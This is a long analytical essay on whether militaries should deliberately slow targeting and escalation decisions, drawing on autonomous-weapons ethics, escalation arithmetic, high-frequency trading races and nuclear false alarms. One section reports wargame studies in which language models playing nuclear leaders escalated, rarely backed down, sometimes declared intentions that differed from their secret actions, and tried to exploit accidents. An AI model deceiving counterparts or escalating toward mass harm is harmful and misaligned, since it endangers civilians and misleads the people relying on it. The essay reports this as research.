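A better tool can remove a reason to wait. Suppose that in the example of the house, software cuts the error rate to 4% within a minute, and another hour of watching would cut it to 2%. Waiting would then save 0.1 lives on average but, at an escape rate of 5%, lose about 0.19, so the air force should strike at once. A rule that still required the hour would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

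However, this argument depends on the tool being more accurate, not just faster. Dear would have to show that it is more accurate where an army intends to use it, and for every judgement he wants to hand over. That will be hardest for judgements about whether civilian deaths are excessive, because there is no set of correct answers to check the tool against.

Schwarz, who was on the same panel, replied that today's systems are not good enough for lethal use, and that replacing human judgement would require extremely reliable and up-to-date data. Her objection about quality is strong, but better systems could resolve it without addressing her claim that a person must take responsibility for killing.

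Filler's position is hard to apply. He criticizes commanders who prefer a predictable human process to a "less proven" but more precise AI tool, yet he also says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically better than an advanced one that nobody understands. These views are compatible only if the commander has good evidence that the new tool is more precise. Without that evidence, caution is reasonable because the tool's error rate is unknown.

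### Deliberating in advance

Devitt proposes combining slow thinking with fast action through advance control directives, in which a commander would decide beforehand what an autonomous weapon may do when nobody can intervene. She borrows the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record which medical treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide.

To prepare the advance control directive that Devitt proposes, a commander works with lawyers, engineers and other specialists to run the weapon through many simulated situations. They slow the simulation down for a cyber defence that acts faster than people can follow, and speed it up for an undersea drone that does very little for long periods. The commander then signs the directive, which sets out the missions and conditions the weapon may operate in, who is responsible for what, and the records the weapon must keep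 for review. Devitt's simpler examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

The proposal is a good reply to the claim that fast action leaves no room for ethics. A ship's crew with 40 seconds to stop a missile cannot hold a serious moral discussion, but the navy can hold one months earlier. Filler likewise argues that commanders can exercise judgement before a weapon goes into action, through testing, legal review and limits on its use. He compares commanders to a ship's captain, who is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep when it happened.

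Decisions made in advance may no longer fit when the time comes. Devitt concedes that advance care directives often fail to produce the results that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly, and she warns armed forces to take this seriously. She also says that an autonomous weapon cannot revise what the commander authorized. That is reassuring, but it becomes dangerous if the orders no longer make sense.

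Suppose a commander authorizes an autonomous boat to attack any fast craft that enters a closed stretch of sea. When she signs, about one in 100 such craft is likely to be civilian. A week later, fighting reaches a nearby port, families flee in speedboats, and the figure rises to 30 in 100. She may have deliberated carefully, but the conditions she considered have since changed.

Out-of-date information is already a danger when people make the decisions. A Just Security essay cites the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one in five strikes had killed civilians, and that flawed or outdated intelligence appeared to explain many of the deaths.

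A directive could expire after a few days, or require the weapon to hold fire when conditions differ from those the commander expected. Under Devitt's scheme, weapons would compare sensor readings with the data used in planning. But a weapon may fail to detect a difference. She describes a sensor that gives a 95% probability that an object is an enemy truck when it is a cardboard cut-out. People therefore need to keep checking the assumptions behind the directive, even if they cannot check each shot, and recall the weapon when those assumptions fail. The directive also needs a short expiry time in case they lose contact with the weapon.

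The case for advance directives is strongest for narrow tasks in places that change little, such as defending a ship from missiles on the open sea. It is much weaker in a town, where a school may open or a family may return home after the directive is written. Directives also take time to write and revise, so an armed force that relies on them to act quickly in battle must do that work beforehand.

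### Enough time or a fixed delay

These arguments support a duty to take enough time rather than a duty to be slow. They require an attacker to keep looking for evidence as long as new evidence could change the decision and the risk of delay is acceptable. They also require a government to find out whether it has a reasonable alternative to war, and someone to have reflected on the killing and be willing to answer for it. More staff, better software or earlier preparation can help meet all these demands without delaying an attack.

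An officer can ask what the extra time would achieve. If a drone can show whether children are in the house, and the officer would cancel the strike on seeing them, the officer has a strong reason to wait for the footage. That reason disappears if no new information will arrive or if the officer intends to strike whatever the drone shows. The officer has reason to shorten the wait if people outside are being attacked, but not to meet a daily output quota.

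A fixed delay may still be useful because people misjudge how much time is enough. In the example of the house, an officer who is eager to strike could reverse the verdict just by estimating the chance of escape at 10% instead of 5%. Similarly, a driver's underlying duty is to drive safely, but legislators set speed limits because many drivers overestimate how fast they can safely go. An armed force could likewise require a minimum review time for strikes on fixed targets, with an exception when people are in immediate danger. The length of the delay would then depend on how often officers misjudge the need for speed, which armed forces would have to learn from their own records.

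## Slower responses as protection against accidental escalation

A duty to wait protects people whom an attacker might otherwise kill by mistake. But a state may also want slower military responses for its own safety. One argument is based on the long history of using walls and obstacles to slow invaders. Another is that automated forces should respond to each other slowly enough for people to notice and stop an exchange of fire that no government intended.

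### Slowing an attacker

The French theorist Paul Virilio argued in *Speed and Politics* (1977) that armed forces constantly seek more speed because the faster side has the advantage. *Decelerating Militaries* (Ramirez, 2024), an undergraduate thesis that applies Virilio's ideas to fighting in cities, repeats an example he took from the British general J. F. C. Fuller: a soldier could see a javelin coming and raise his shield, but a bullet arrives too fast to parry.

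If speed helps an attacker, a defender gains by slowing the attacker down. Trenches and walls are built to do this, while cities do it partly by accident, through narrow streets and barriers. Virilio thought military engineers aimed to control an army's movements, and sometimes even to ease them, rather than simply stop them. A city wall fits that description because its gates can open for the defenders and close to everyone else.

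Ramirez describes how this worked in the Chechen capital, Grozny, in the 1990s. Small groups of fighters waited in high-rise buildings and guided Russian columns into streets where the vehicles had to line up. The Russians were much stronger but could not use their strength quickly. Russian forces then reduced whole blocks to rubble, so slowing the attacker helped the defenders but did not protect the residents.

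This history supports slowing an enemy but does not by itself support slowing oneself, because the advantage comes from the difference between the two sides' speeds. If invaders need two days to reach a bridge and the defenders need three to reinforce it, a minefield that delays the invaders by two days saves the bridge. If the defenders also take two days longer to decide, they still arrive too late. Ramirez does want international law to slow the development and use of military technology on all sides, but because fast weapons harm civilians in cities, which is a separate argument.

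Fortifications can indirectly give a defender more time to decide, because a force that can survive a first attack has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. A garrison behind a thick wall can wait to find out whether the riders outside are enemies, while soldiers camped in the open may feel they have to shoot first. Concrete aircraft shelters give air forces the same advantage today.

### How an exchange could start by accident

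*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not mean to do, for example because a weapon malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but unknowingly crosses a line its opponent cares about. Both kinds could occur together between two automated forces.

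Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine swarms of autonomous weapons facing each other at close range during a political crisis. Each side fears losing its swarm if it doesn't use it first, so each has programmed its weapons to react within a split second. A sensor on one side then mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame.

The first side's software might then send drones towards the supposed launcher. The other side's software would reasonably classify the approaching drones as an attack and shoot some of them down. The first side's software would respond to these losses by firing on the ships that shot. Because only the first reading was wrong, an officer who checked the latest report would find a genuine attack, so a check is most useful before the first reply.

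In *The Politics of Speed* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala describes how accidental escalation could happen without a faulty sensor. One side's AI estimates a 70% chance of aggression and puts its forces on the defensive. The other side's AI treats that as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the original forecast. Marwala calls this kind of sudden escalation a "flash war". His essay offers no real case of one, but it identifies a risk that better sensors would not remove.

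Altmann and Sauer add that nobody can test such an encounter beforehand. An armed force can simulate its own swarm thousands of times, but it can only guess how the opposing swarm will react, because rivals keep their software secret. Automatic trading halts stopped the stock-market crash of May 2010, which fast trading software had helped to cause, but no authority above states can impose a halt on two armies.

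This warning applies only if both sides have autonomous weapons. It gives a state no reason to slow its attacks on an opponent without them, although the law and ethics of checking targets may still give it one.

### What a delay changes

The benefit of a delay depends on how large each reply is and how long people need to step in. Let r be the size of each reply compared with the previous move, d the time between moves, and T the time people need to intervene. By the time they do, the moves have grown by a factor of

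growth = r^(T/d)

The table assumes that people need 30 minutes. It compares replies that are 20% larger than the previous move with replies that are 10% smaller.

| Time between moves | Replies in 30 minutes | Growth when r = 1.2 | Growth when r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 237 | 0.04 |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 1.2 | 0.90 |

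Suppose an exchange begins with one missile, and each move after that is 20% larger than the one before. After half an hour, the two sides together have fired about 1,400 missiles if a move comes every minute, but about five if a move comes every ten minutes.

The delay gives people longer to stop the exchange while it is small, but it does not make either side less inclined to escalate. At one move every ten minutes, the moves still grow 237-fold in a five-hour exchange. If each reply is smaller than the last, as in the final column, faster replies end the exchange sooner.

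Limiting the size of replies can therefore do as much as delaying them. At one move a minute, if each reply is 2% larger than the last instead of 20% larger, attacks grow only 1.8-fold in half an hour. Software could also reply at once to small attacks but stop and ask a person before firing more than twice the original amount. In the example, it would stop before the fourth reply. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a complete ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic but that "circuit breakers" are vital.

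The arithmetic also suggests that one side can slow an exchange by itself. If one side replies after a minute and the other after ten, only four or five replies fit into half an hour, and the moves grow 2.1- to 2.5-fold. This assumes that the faster side waits for an answer before it fires again, which it might do if it has mistaken a glint for a rocket but will not do if it has planned an invasion.

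Real exchanges would not follow the formula for long, because missiles run out and governments change their minds. The people who step in might also make matters worse by ordering a larger strike than the software would have. And a delay is useful only if somebody is watching. Altmann and Sauer recall an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. The price took weeks to climb that high, so either seller could have stopped it much sooner. The error did no harm because nobody bought the book, but an army that failed to watch its software for even an hour might let a conflict escalate.

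### Pressure on governments in a fast war

Fast fighting with conventional weapons could also push governments towards dangerous nuclear policies. The political scientist Michael Horowitz considered this in *When Speed Kills* (2019). According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the article is about how autonomous weapons affect arms races and the stability of deterrence, including the risk of escalation during a war.

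Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders may fear an enemy using AI will defeat their conventional forces before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, or authorize local commanders in advance to fire nuclear weapons. Either policy would make a mistake more dangerous. If both sides slowed their conventional operations, leaders would have less reason to adopt these policies.

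Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this. Nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so they would not necessarily lack a policy if they were defeated quickly. Leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have a motive to avoid reckless automation. He thinks the danger is greatest for governments that doubt whether their nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back, since they have more reason to hurry.

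He also points out that automation can give leaders more time. If software detects a missile launch sooner, they have more of the missile's flight time to decide what to do. An automated defence that shoots down incoming missiles might let a government wait before it strikes back.

This is a good objection to slowing every part of the decision cycle, but it does not support an automatic counter-attack. As with targeting software, saving time helps only if forces do not also fire sooner. A state could therefore speed up its sensors and missile interception while slowing its decisions to strike the other side's territory.

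Horowitz concludes that both sides of this debate have logical arguments and that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle it. Armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems, so researchers still have to rely mostly on games and simulations.

### A wargame with autonomous systems

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame in which both sides commanded crewed forces and AI-enabled, autonomous ones. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they increased it to signal their commitment to the fight.

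The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting an opponent's signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate. In the loop described above, such a machine might respond to a retreat as if it were another attack.

The players' use of autonomy settings reveals a problem with slowing responses. If a fast automatic response shows resolve, an opponent may take a switch to slower settings as a sign that resolve is weakening. To avoid this, a government would have to adopt the delay before a crisis or explain it convincingly during one.

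Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory. A single game can show that speed may cause escalation, but not how often it would do so or whether a ten-minute delay would have prevented it. To test this, researchers could compare games that differ only in how long automated systems wait before responding. An article in War on the Rocks describes a similar comparison, in which all groups of players faced the same scenario of an aircraft being shot down, but some were told it was a drone and others that it had a crew.

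### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. In the first such studies, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) objects that this early work mostly used single decisions or simplified games, in which players cannot build a reputation or learn about each other.

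Payne ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale that the models could not see. Nuclear threats and alerts started at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons started at 450, and full nuclear war scored 1,000.

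Nine games had no stated deadline, and the other 12 had a fixed last turn. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two conditions. The median of its highest escalation level in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with one. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions.

This result should not be read as evidence about haste, because the deadlines did not give the models less time to think on each turn. They set a known final turn, after which a losing player could gain nothing from having shown restraint. The scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines from those without, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

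If people react in a similar way, two armies that agree to hold fire until noon may both prepare to strike at 11:59. A pause that lasts until both sides have checked whether their warnings are accurate would have no fixed deadline, although either side could drag out the checks.

Payne's game also included accidents, in which the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The program told the player about the mistake but showed the opponent only the action. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, an accident had raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them dangerously unpredictable.

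A delay would give a government time to tell its opponent that an attack was an accident. The opponent might not believe it, as Payne's accidents illustrate, because a state that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to say the same thing. The government would therefore need to offer some proof, such as a visible withdrawal.

The models seldom backed down. After one model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In the terms of the worked example, their replies tended to be at least as large as the moves that provoked them. Delay would be most useful between players like these, but it would not change how they respond to each other.

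### What the simulations leave out

Language models playing heads of state are a poor substitute for the software in a missile battery or a drone swarm, which may follow fixed rules and react in milliseconds. The models also differ from human leaders, who can be afraid and whose families may live in the target area. Payne found large differences among three models in the same game, so a result for one model is weak evidence of how another model, or its own successor, would behave.

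The rules and wording of a simulation can also shape the outcome. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares nine models in a game about a fictional resource, varying only the language of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Only one of the two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, and it wins immediately if it launches them. A model may therefore launch because it understood the rules, so its choice doesn't show how it would advise a government that feared retaliation.

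That design carefully changes one thing at a time, but neither it nor Payne's tournament varied how long each side waited before replying. The simulations support the concern that some automated players escalate, but the argument that delay helps still rests mainly on reasoning like that in the worked example.

### Delay and the seizure of territory

An enemy who knows that a state will reply slowly may try to seize territory before the reply comes. The defender would then have to choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger war to reverse it. Altmann and Sauer themselves think autonomous swarms will make planned surprise attacks more tempting, because swarms could be cheap, hard to stop and able to attack without risking soldiers' lives.

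Payne's games offer some support for this objection. GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint signalled to the other two models that they could escalate safely, and it lost every open-ended match against them. But GPT-5.2's replies were weak rather than late. If a state promises a strong reply after an hour's check, an opponent may still take the threat seriously.

There is also evidence from a wargame that slower machines lose small battles. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) changed the rules of a commercial board game to compare kinds of combat vehicle. Remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that fully autonomous and crewed ones could exploit. But the researchers wrote these differences into the rules, so the game shows what follows from their assumptions and doesn't test whether those assumptions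 are correct.

How much an invader gains from a defender's delay depends on how long the delay lasts and which actions it covers. If a landing force needs six hours to take an island, a ten-minute pause takes up less than 3% of that time, while a 12-hour pause lets the invader finish. The defender can also keep firing at landing craft in its waters and delay only its strikes on bases in the enemy's homeland. This would let it resist the seizure while leaving time to stop a wider exchange of strikes.

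A pause would work less well where forces cannot easily tell an intrusion from an attack, or where a few minutes decide the battle. Two swarms 500 metres apart may have no time for a useful pause. Keeping them further apart would give people that time without requiring either side to hold fire under attack.

### The absence of an accidental war

Horowitz and colleagues note that there is no known case of an accidental war, although states have escalated unintentionally in crises and during wars. Sceptics can fairly ask why armed forces should accept the disadvantage of slower decisions to prevent something with no known precedent.

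Past crises are less reassuring about automated forces than about human ones, because people made most of the decisions in them. This includes the nuclear false alarms in which, as Altmann and Sauer point out, officers had time to double-check. Large autonomous forces have hardly faced each other. Even if they had met in 20 dangerous encounters without a war, that would not prove much. If each encounter carried a 14% risk of war, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 20 would pass without one.

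People can keep an incident from escalating. In March 2023 a Russian fighter flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. The drone was lost, but the Americans did not retaliate with force. According to CNAS (2024), an American research centre, the pilot's behaviour would have violated a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew. An automated escort with orders to defend the drone might have shot the fighter down and killed its pilot, leaving the two governments with a much more serious crisis.

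Preventing such incidents would also reduce how often a delay is needed. After a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, Breaking Defense (2024) reported a proposal that Washington lead in setting rules to keep American and Chinese drones from colliding. Such rules would help prevent accidents at close range, but they would not stop software from mistaking sunlight for a rocket. Armed forces would still need time to check a warning before acting on it.

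## The economic case for slowing a race in speed

Even if faster forces never cause an accidental war, competing for speed may be a poor use of money. Economists have studied this problem in financial markets, where firms spend heavily to react a few millionths of a second before their rivals. Their work is about exchanges, so applying it to armies is arguing by analogy.

### Why equal spending cancels out

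In a contest, the advantage comes from being faster than the rival. Suppose each of two rivals can pay 10 for a faster system that lets it take 15 from the other. The table shows the result for the first side.

| | Second side does not pay | Second side pays |
|---|---|---|
| First side does not pay | 0 | −15 |
| First side pays | +5 | −10 |

Suppose an improvement in speed costs 10 and lets the side that buys it take 15 from its rival. If both sides buy it, each takes 15 and loses 15, so each ends 10 worse off than if neither had bought it. But buying is the better choice for each side whatever the other does. If its rival doesn't buy, it gains 5 instead of nothing, and if its rival does, it loses 10 instead of 15. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The next improvement presents the same choice, so after five rounds each side could have spent 50 without getting ahead.

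The spending is less wasteful if speed would also be useful without a rival. A faster data network might get wounded soldiers to hospital sooner. If that benefit is worth 4 to each side, each ends only 6 worse off, and if it is worth 12, both gain. The argument for slowing the race therefore applies best to speed that is useful only for acting before an opponent. In its AI strategy, as quoted by CNA, the US Defense Department expects military AI to be "a race for the foreseeable future", but some of what it buys for that race would be useful without a rival.

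### High-frequency trading

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race among traders on modern exchanges' rule of processing orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a dealer has offered to sell a share at £10.00 when news raises its value to £10.02. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price, a practice traders call sniping. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first.

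Some firm wins this race even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and has the same equipment. If ten equally fast firms react and one of them is the dealer who made the offer, there is a 90% chance that one of the other nine accepts it before the dealer can withdraw it. Dealers cover these losses by charging all investors a little more to trade. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), extra competition does not end the race because it only raises the speed a firm needs to win.

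*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. It used every message that traders sent over 43 days in 2015, including the failed orders that ordinary market records omit. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second, for an average prize of about £2. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

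Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. Extrapolating from British data, they also estimate that traders compete for about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This figure does not measure what traders spend on speed.

They also credit electronic trading as a whole with making markets cheaper to use, and think ordinary savers need not worry about the races. So one can oppose the race for the last few microseconds and still support computerised trading. An army could likewise gain a great deal from replacing paper files with computers but very little from being slightly quicker than an equally well-equipped opponent.

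### Auctions and deliberate delays

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price. If one firm is 100 microseconds faster than another, its lead matters only when news arrives late enough that the slower firm can't react before the auction but the faster one can. That window is about 0.1% of each interval. Even then, if several firms are fast enough to react, they have to compete on price, because arriving first no longer wins the trade.

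IEX, an American exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). An equal delay does not change who arrives first, so it protects dealers only because the exchange can update some of their prices in the meantime.

The same distinction between adding a delay and setting a minimum time would apply to armies. If one force decides in two minutes and its rival in five, adding ten minutes to both leaves the first force three minutes ahead, so both still have a reason to pay for more speed. If both must instead take at least ten minutes, the first force loses its lead, and neither side gains from being able to decide faster than that.

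Taiwan is a rare test of slower trading because its stock exchange matched orders in auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared shares in its 100 largest companies with Korean shares. After the switch, dealers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and trading costs rose in the most heavily traded shares. In less traded shares, other savings cancelled out the increase.

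Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports the opposite for investors, finding that more than twice as many shares were on offer at the quoted prices and that trading was cheaper. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with a stake in continuous markets, but a more recent study that Aldridge describes also found benefits, mainly for small and medium-sized companies. The switch came at the start of the pandemic, which makes all these results less certain.

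Auctions also have drawbacks. No one can trade between them, so prices take longer to reflect news. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that even traders with urgent needs have to wait. A common delay for armies would likewise hold up an army under attack, so it would need an exemption for immediate defence.

A delay long enough to end a speed race may still be too short to stabilize a market. The theoretical model in *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) suggests that auctions up to a second apart would do little for stability, and that an exchange might have to hold them about once an hour.

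### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000, worth some $1.9 billion, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by the American regulators the CFTC and SEC, quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Other investors were selling too, and there were not enough buyers.

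High-frequency traders then passed more than 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, so the heavy trading reflected little real demand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the most active of these traders had not changed their pattern of trading as prices fell, so the market could become dangerous without their software malfunctioning.

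At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that the contract rose from 1,056.75 to 1,097 in the next three minutes, a gain of almost 4%. The original program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return.

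This is encouraging, but it is only one event, and nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause. An advisory committee later said the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The New York Stock Exchange had less success when it slowed trading in some shares while rival exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* reported that regulators at first suspected this had made the crash worse. A pause is more likely to work if traders cannot avoid it by using another exchange.

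### Why armies cannot copy the exchanges

An exchange can delay every trader by the same amount, record when each order arrives and refuse to deal with anyone who breaks the rules, but no body has comparable power over states. The United Nations Security Council can order states to act, but any of its five permanent members can veto such an order. Armed forces also keep their decision times secret, so a state could not easily tell whether its rival was keeping to a ten-minute minimum.

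Even a body with the power to slow a race may not want to. Exchanges earn money from trading volume, and Indriawan and colleagues found that volume rose in Taiwan after batch auctions ended. They think this helps explain why so few exchanges have adopted such auctions.

States also have more at stake than traders. A trader who loses a race loses a few pounds, and an exchange can sometimes cancel a mistaken trade, but a state may lose territory or lives that no authority can restore. States therefore have more reason to keep racing, even if both sides would be better off stopping. The trading research explains why such a race persists, but it does not give states a way to end it.

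### The bottleneck argument

Faster decisions may also do little to speed up an attack. If deciding takes 10 minutes of a 60-minute attack cycle, deciding ten times faster saves 9 minutes, or 15%. Even an instant decision would save only 10 minutes, because the aircraft still has to reach the target. Doubling the decision time would lengthen the cycle by a sixth.

These proportions vary between operations. In the al-Mansur strike of 2003, staff work took at least 33 of the 45 minutes. Doing it ten times faster would have saved about 30 minutes, or two thirds of the total, so the bottleneck argument would have been weak there.

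When a force works on many targets at once, its slowest stage limits how many it can hit. If its analysts can approve 20 targets a day and its aircraft can hit 50, faster approval could raise the number of strikes to 50 a day but no further. If the analysts could already approve 200, they could spend four times as long on each target without reducing the number of strikes, though each target would still have to wait for its review.

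Analysts used to be an obvious bottleneck. CNA recalls that by 2010 the US Air Force worried it was "swimming in sensors and drowning in data" because people had to review too many hours of video by hand. Software has since taken over much of that work, so the bottleneck may now be aircraft or munitions.

The published totals for the Iran war are consistent with such a shift. American forces hit about 460 targets a day up to 11 March 2026. O'Connor's figure of 13,000 after a month averages about 430 a day, if it counts the same kind of strike. The rate did not rise, despite Maven's speed. Commanders may have been short of aircraft or weapons, but they may also have run out of worthwhile targets or chosen a steady pace.

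### Munitions, staff and the length of wars

Faster targeting can empty a stockpile sooner. A supply of 6,000 guided weapons lasts 60 days if a force fires 100 a day, but only 15 days if it fires 400. The faster rate makes sense if the early strikes decide the war, but otherwise the force has to wait for factories to replace what it used.

Careful review can save weapons as well as lives. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominated targets, extending each review from 20 seconds to 30 minutes took about 494 more hours and prevented 60 mistaken approvals. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and each strike uses one $30,000 bomb, the extra time costs about $49,000 and saves $1.8 million in bombs. Even if the assumed error rates are far too optimistic, preventing two mistaken strikes would cover the cost of the extra time.

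The strongest economic argument against slowing down is that AI lets far fewer people do the same work. If 20 people can match a 2,000-person targeting cell, as claimed, and each person costs $150,000 a year, the army saves about $297 million a year. Requiring half-hour reviews would use up some of that saving, because keeping one reviewer's post filled day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week.

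| Targets reviewed for 30 minutes each | Reviewers on duty at any time | Reviewers employed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 21 | 88 | $13 million |
| 1,000 an hour, day and night | 500 | 2,100 | $315 million |

At 1,000 targets a day, the army could pay for careful review and keep most of the saving. At 1,000 an hour, the US Army's stated goal, the reviewers would cost more than the old cell if the army sustained that rate around the clock. It could reduce the bill by letting reviewers dismiss weak nominations quickly and reserving the half-hour review for targets it intends to strike. Money may also matter less than training, since an army cannot hire hundreds of experienced analysts when a war begins.

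A shorter war could outweigh all these costs. If a war costs $1 billion a day, ending it one day sooner would save enough to pay for the 88 reviewers for about 75 years. Anyone making this argument has to show that approving targets faster would end the war sooner. With enough reviewers, a half-hour check delays each strike by half an hour but does not reduce the number of strikes in a day.

Cheaper targeting could also raise total spending. CNA warns that AI may lower the cost of going to war, which would make governments more willing to fight. If software halves the cost of a strike and a government responds by ordering three times as many strikes, it spends 50% more.

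## Nuclear alert levels and the objection that slowing is unstable

The longest-running dispute about slowing a military response concerns nuclear missiles. The United States and Russia keep many of theirs ready to fire within minutes, and both can launch on warning, before any enemy warhead lands. Critics have argued for decades that this gives leaders too little time to discover a false alarm. Defenders of high alert reply that forces that take longer to launch would make a crisis more dangerous, because both sides would rush to get them ready.

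### From missile launch to a president's decision

Bruce Blair, a missile-launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, explains in *Loose Cannons* (2020) that the policy requires early detection, a quick decision by the president and rapid action by the crews. His timeline, *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), describes minute by minute how the United States would respond to missiles fired from Russia.

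| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers contact the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
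| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order, and crews verify it and prepare their missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

The president has about seven minutes to deliberate, and the radar results arrive during that time. If they come at minute 10, almost all seven minutes remain, but if they come at minute 15, only two do. The defense secretary does not have to approve the order. Other senior advisers join the call if they can do so in time, but Blair says they sometimes fail to in exercises and real incidents. Missiles fired from a submarine near the American coast could land in 10 to 15 minutes, leaving hardly any time to deliberate.

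In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time the first Russian warheads have landed. Bombers start firing cruise missiles or dropping bombs after about eight hours. The main reason the president has to decide by minute 17 is therefore to save the land-based missiles, whose silos Russia can locate and target in advance. Launching on warning does not stop the incoming warheads, and nobody can recall a missile after firing it.

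### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet attack. A test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and dismissed the warning after about six minutes.

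On 3 June 1980, US warning screens showed changing and inconsistent numbers of missiles because a faulty computer chip was putting stray digits into routine messages. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established, within minutes, that the sensors had detected no missiles. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once received a night-time report of 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was about to telephone Carter when another call told him it was a false alarm. Historians are unsure whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

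On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system signalled the launch of five American missiles, one after another. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real before ground radars could have confirmed it. After about five minutes he called it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

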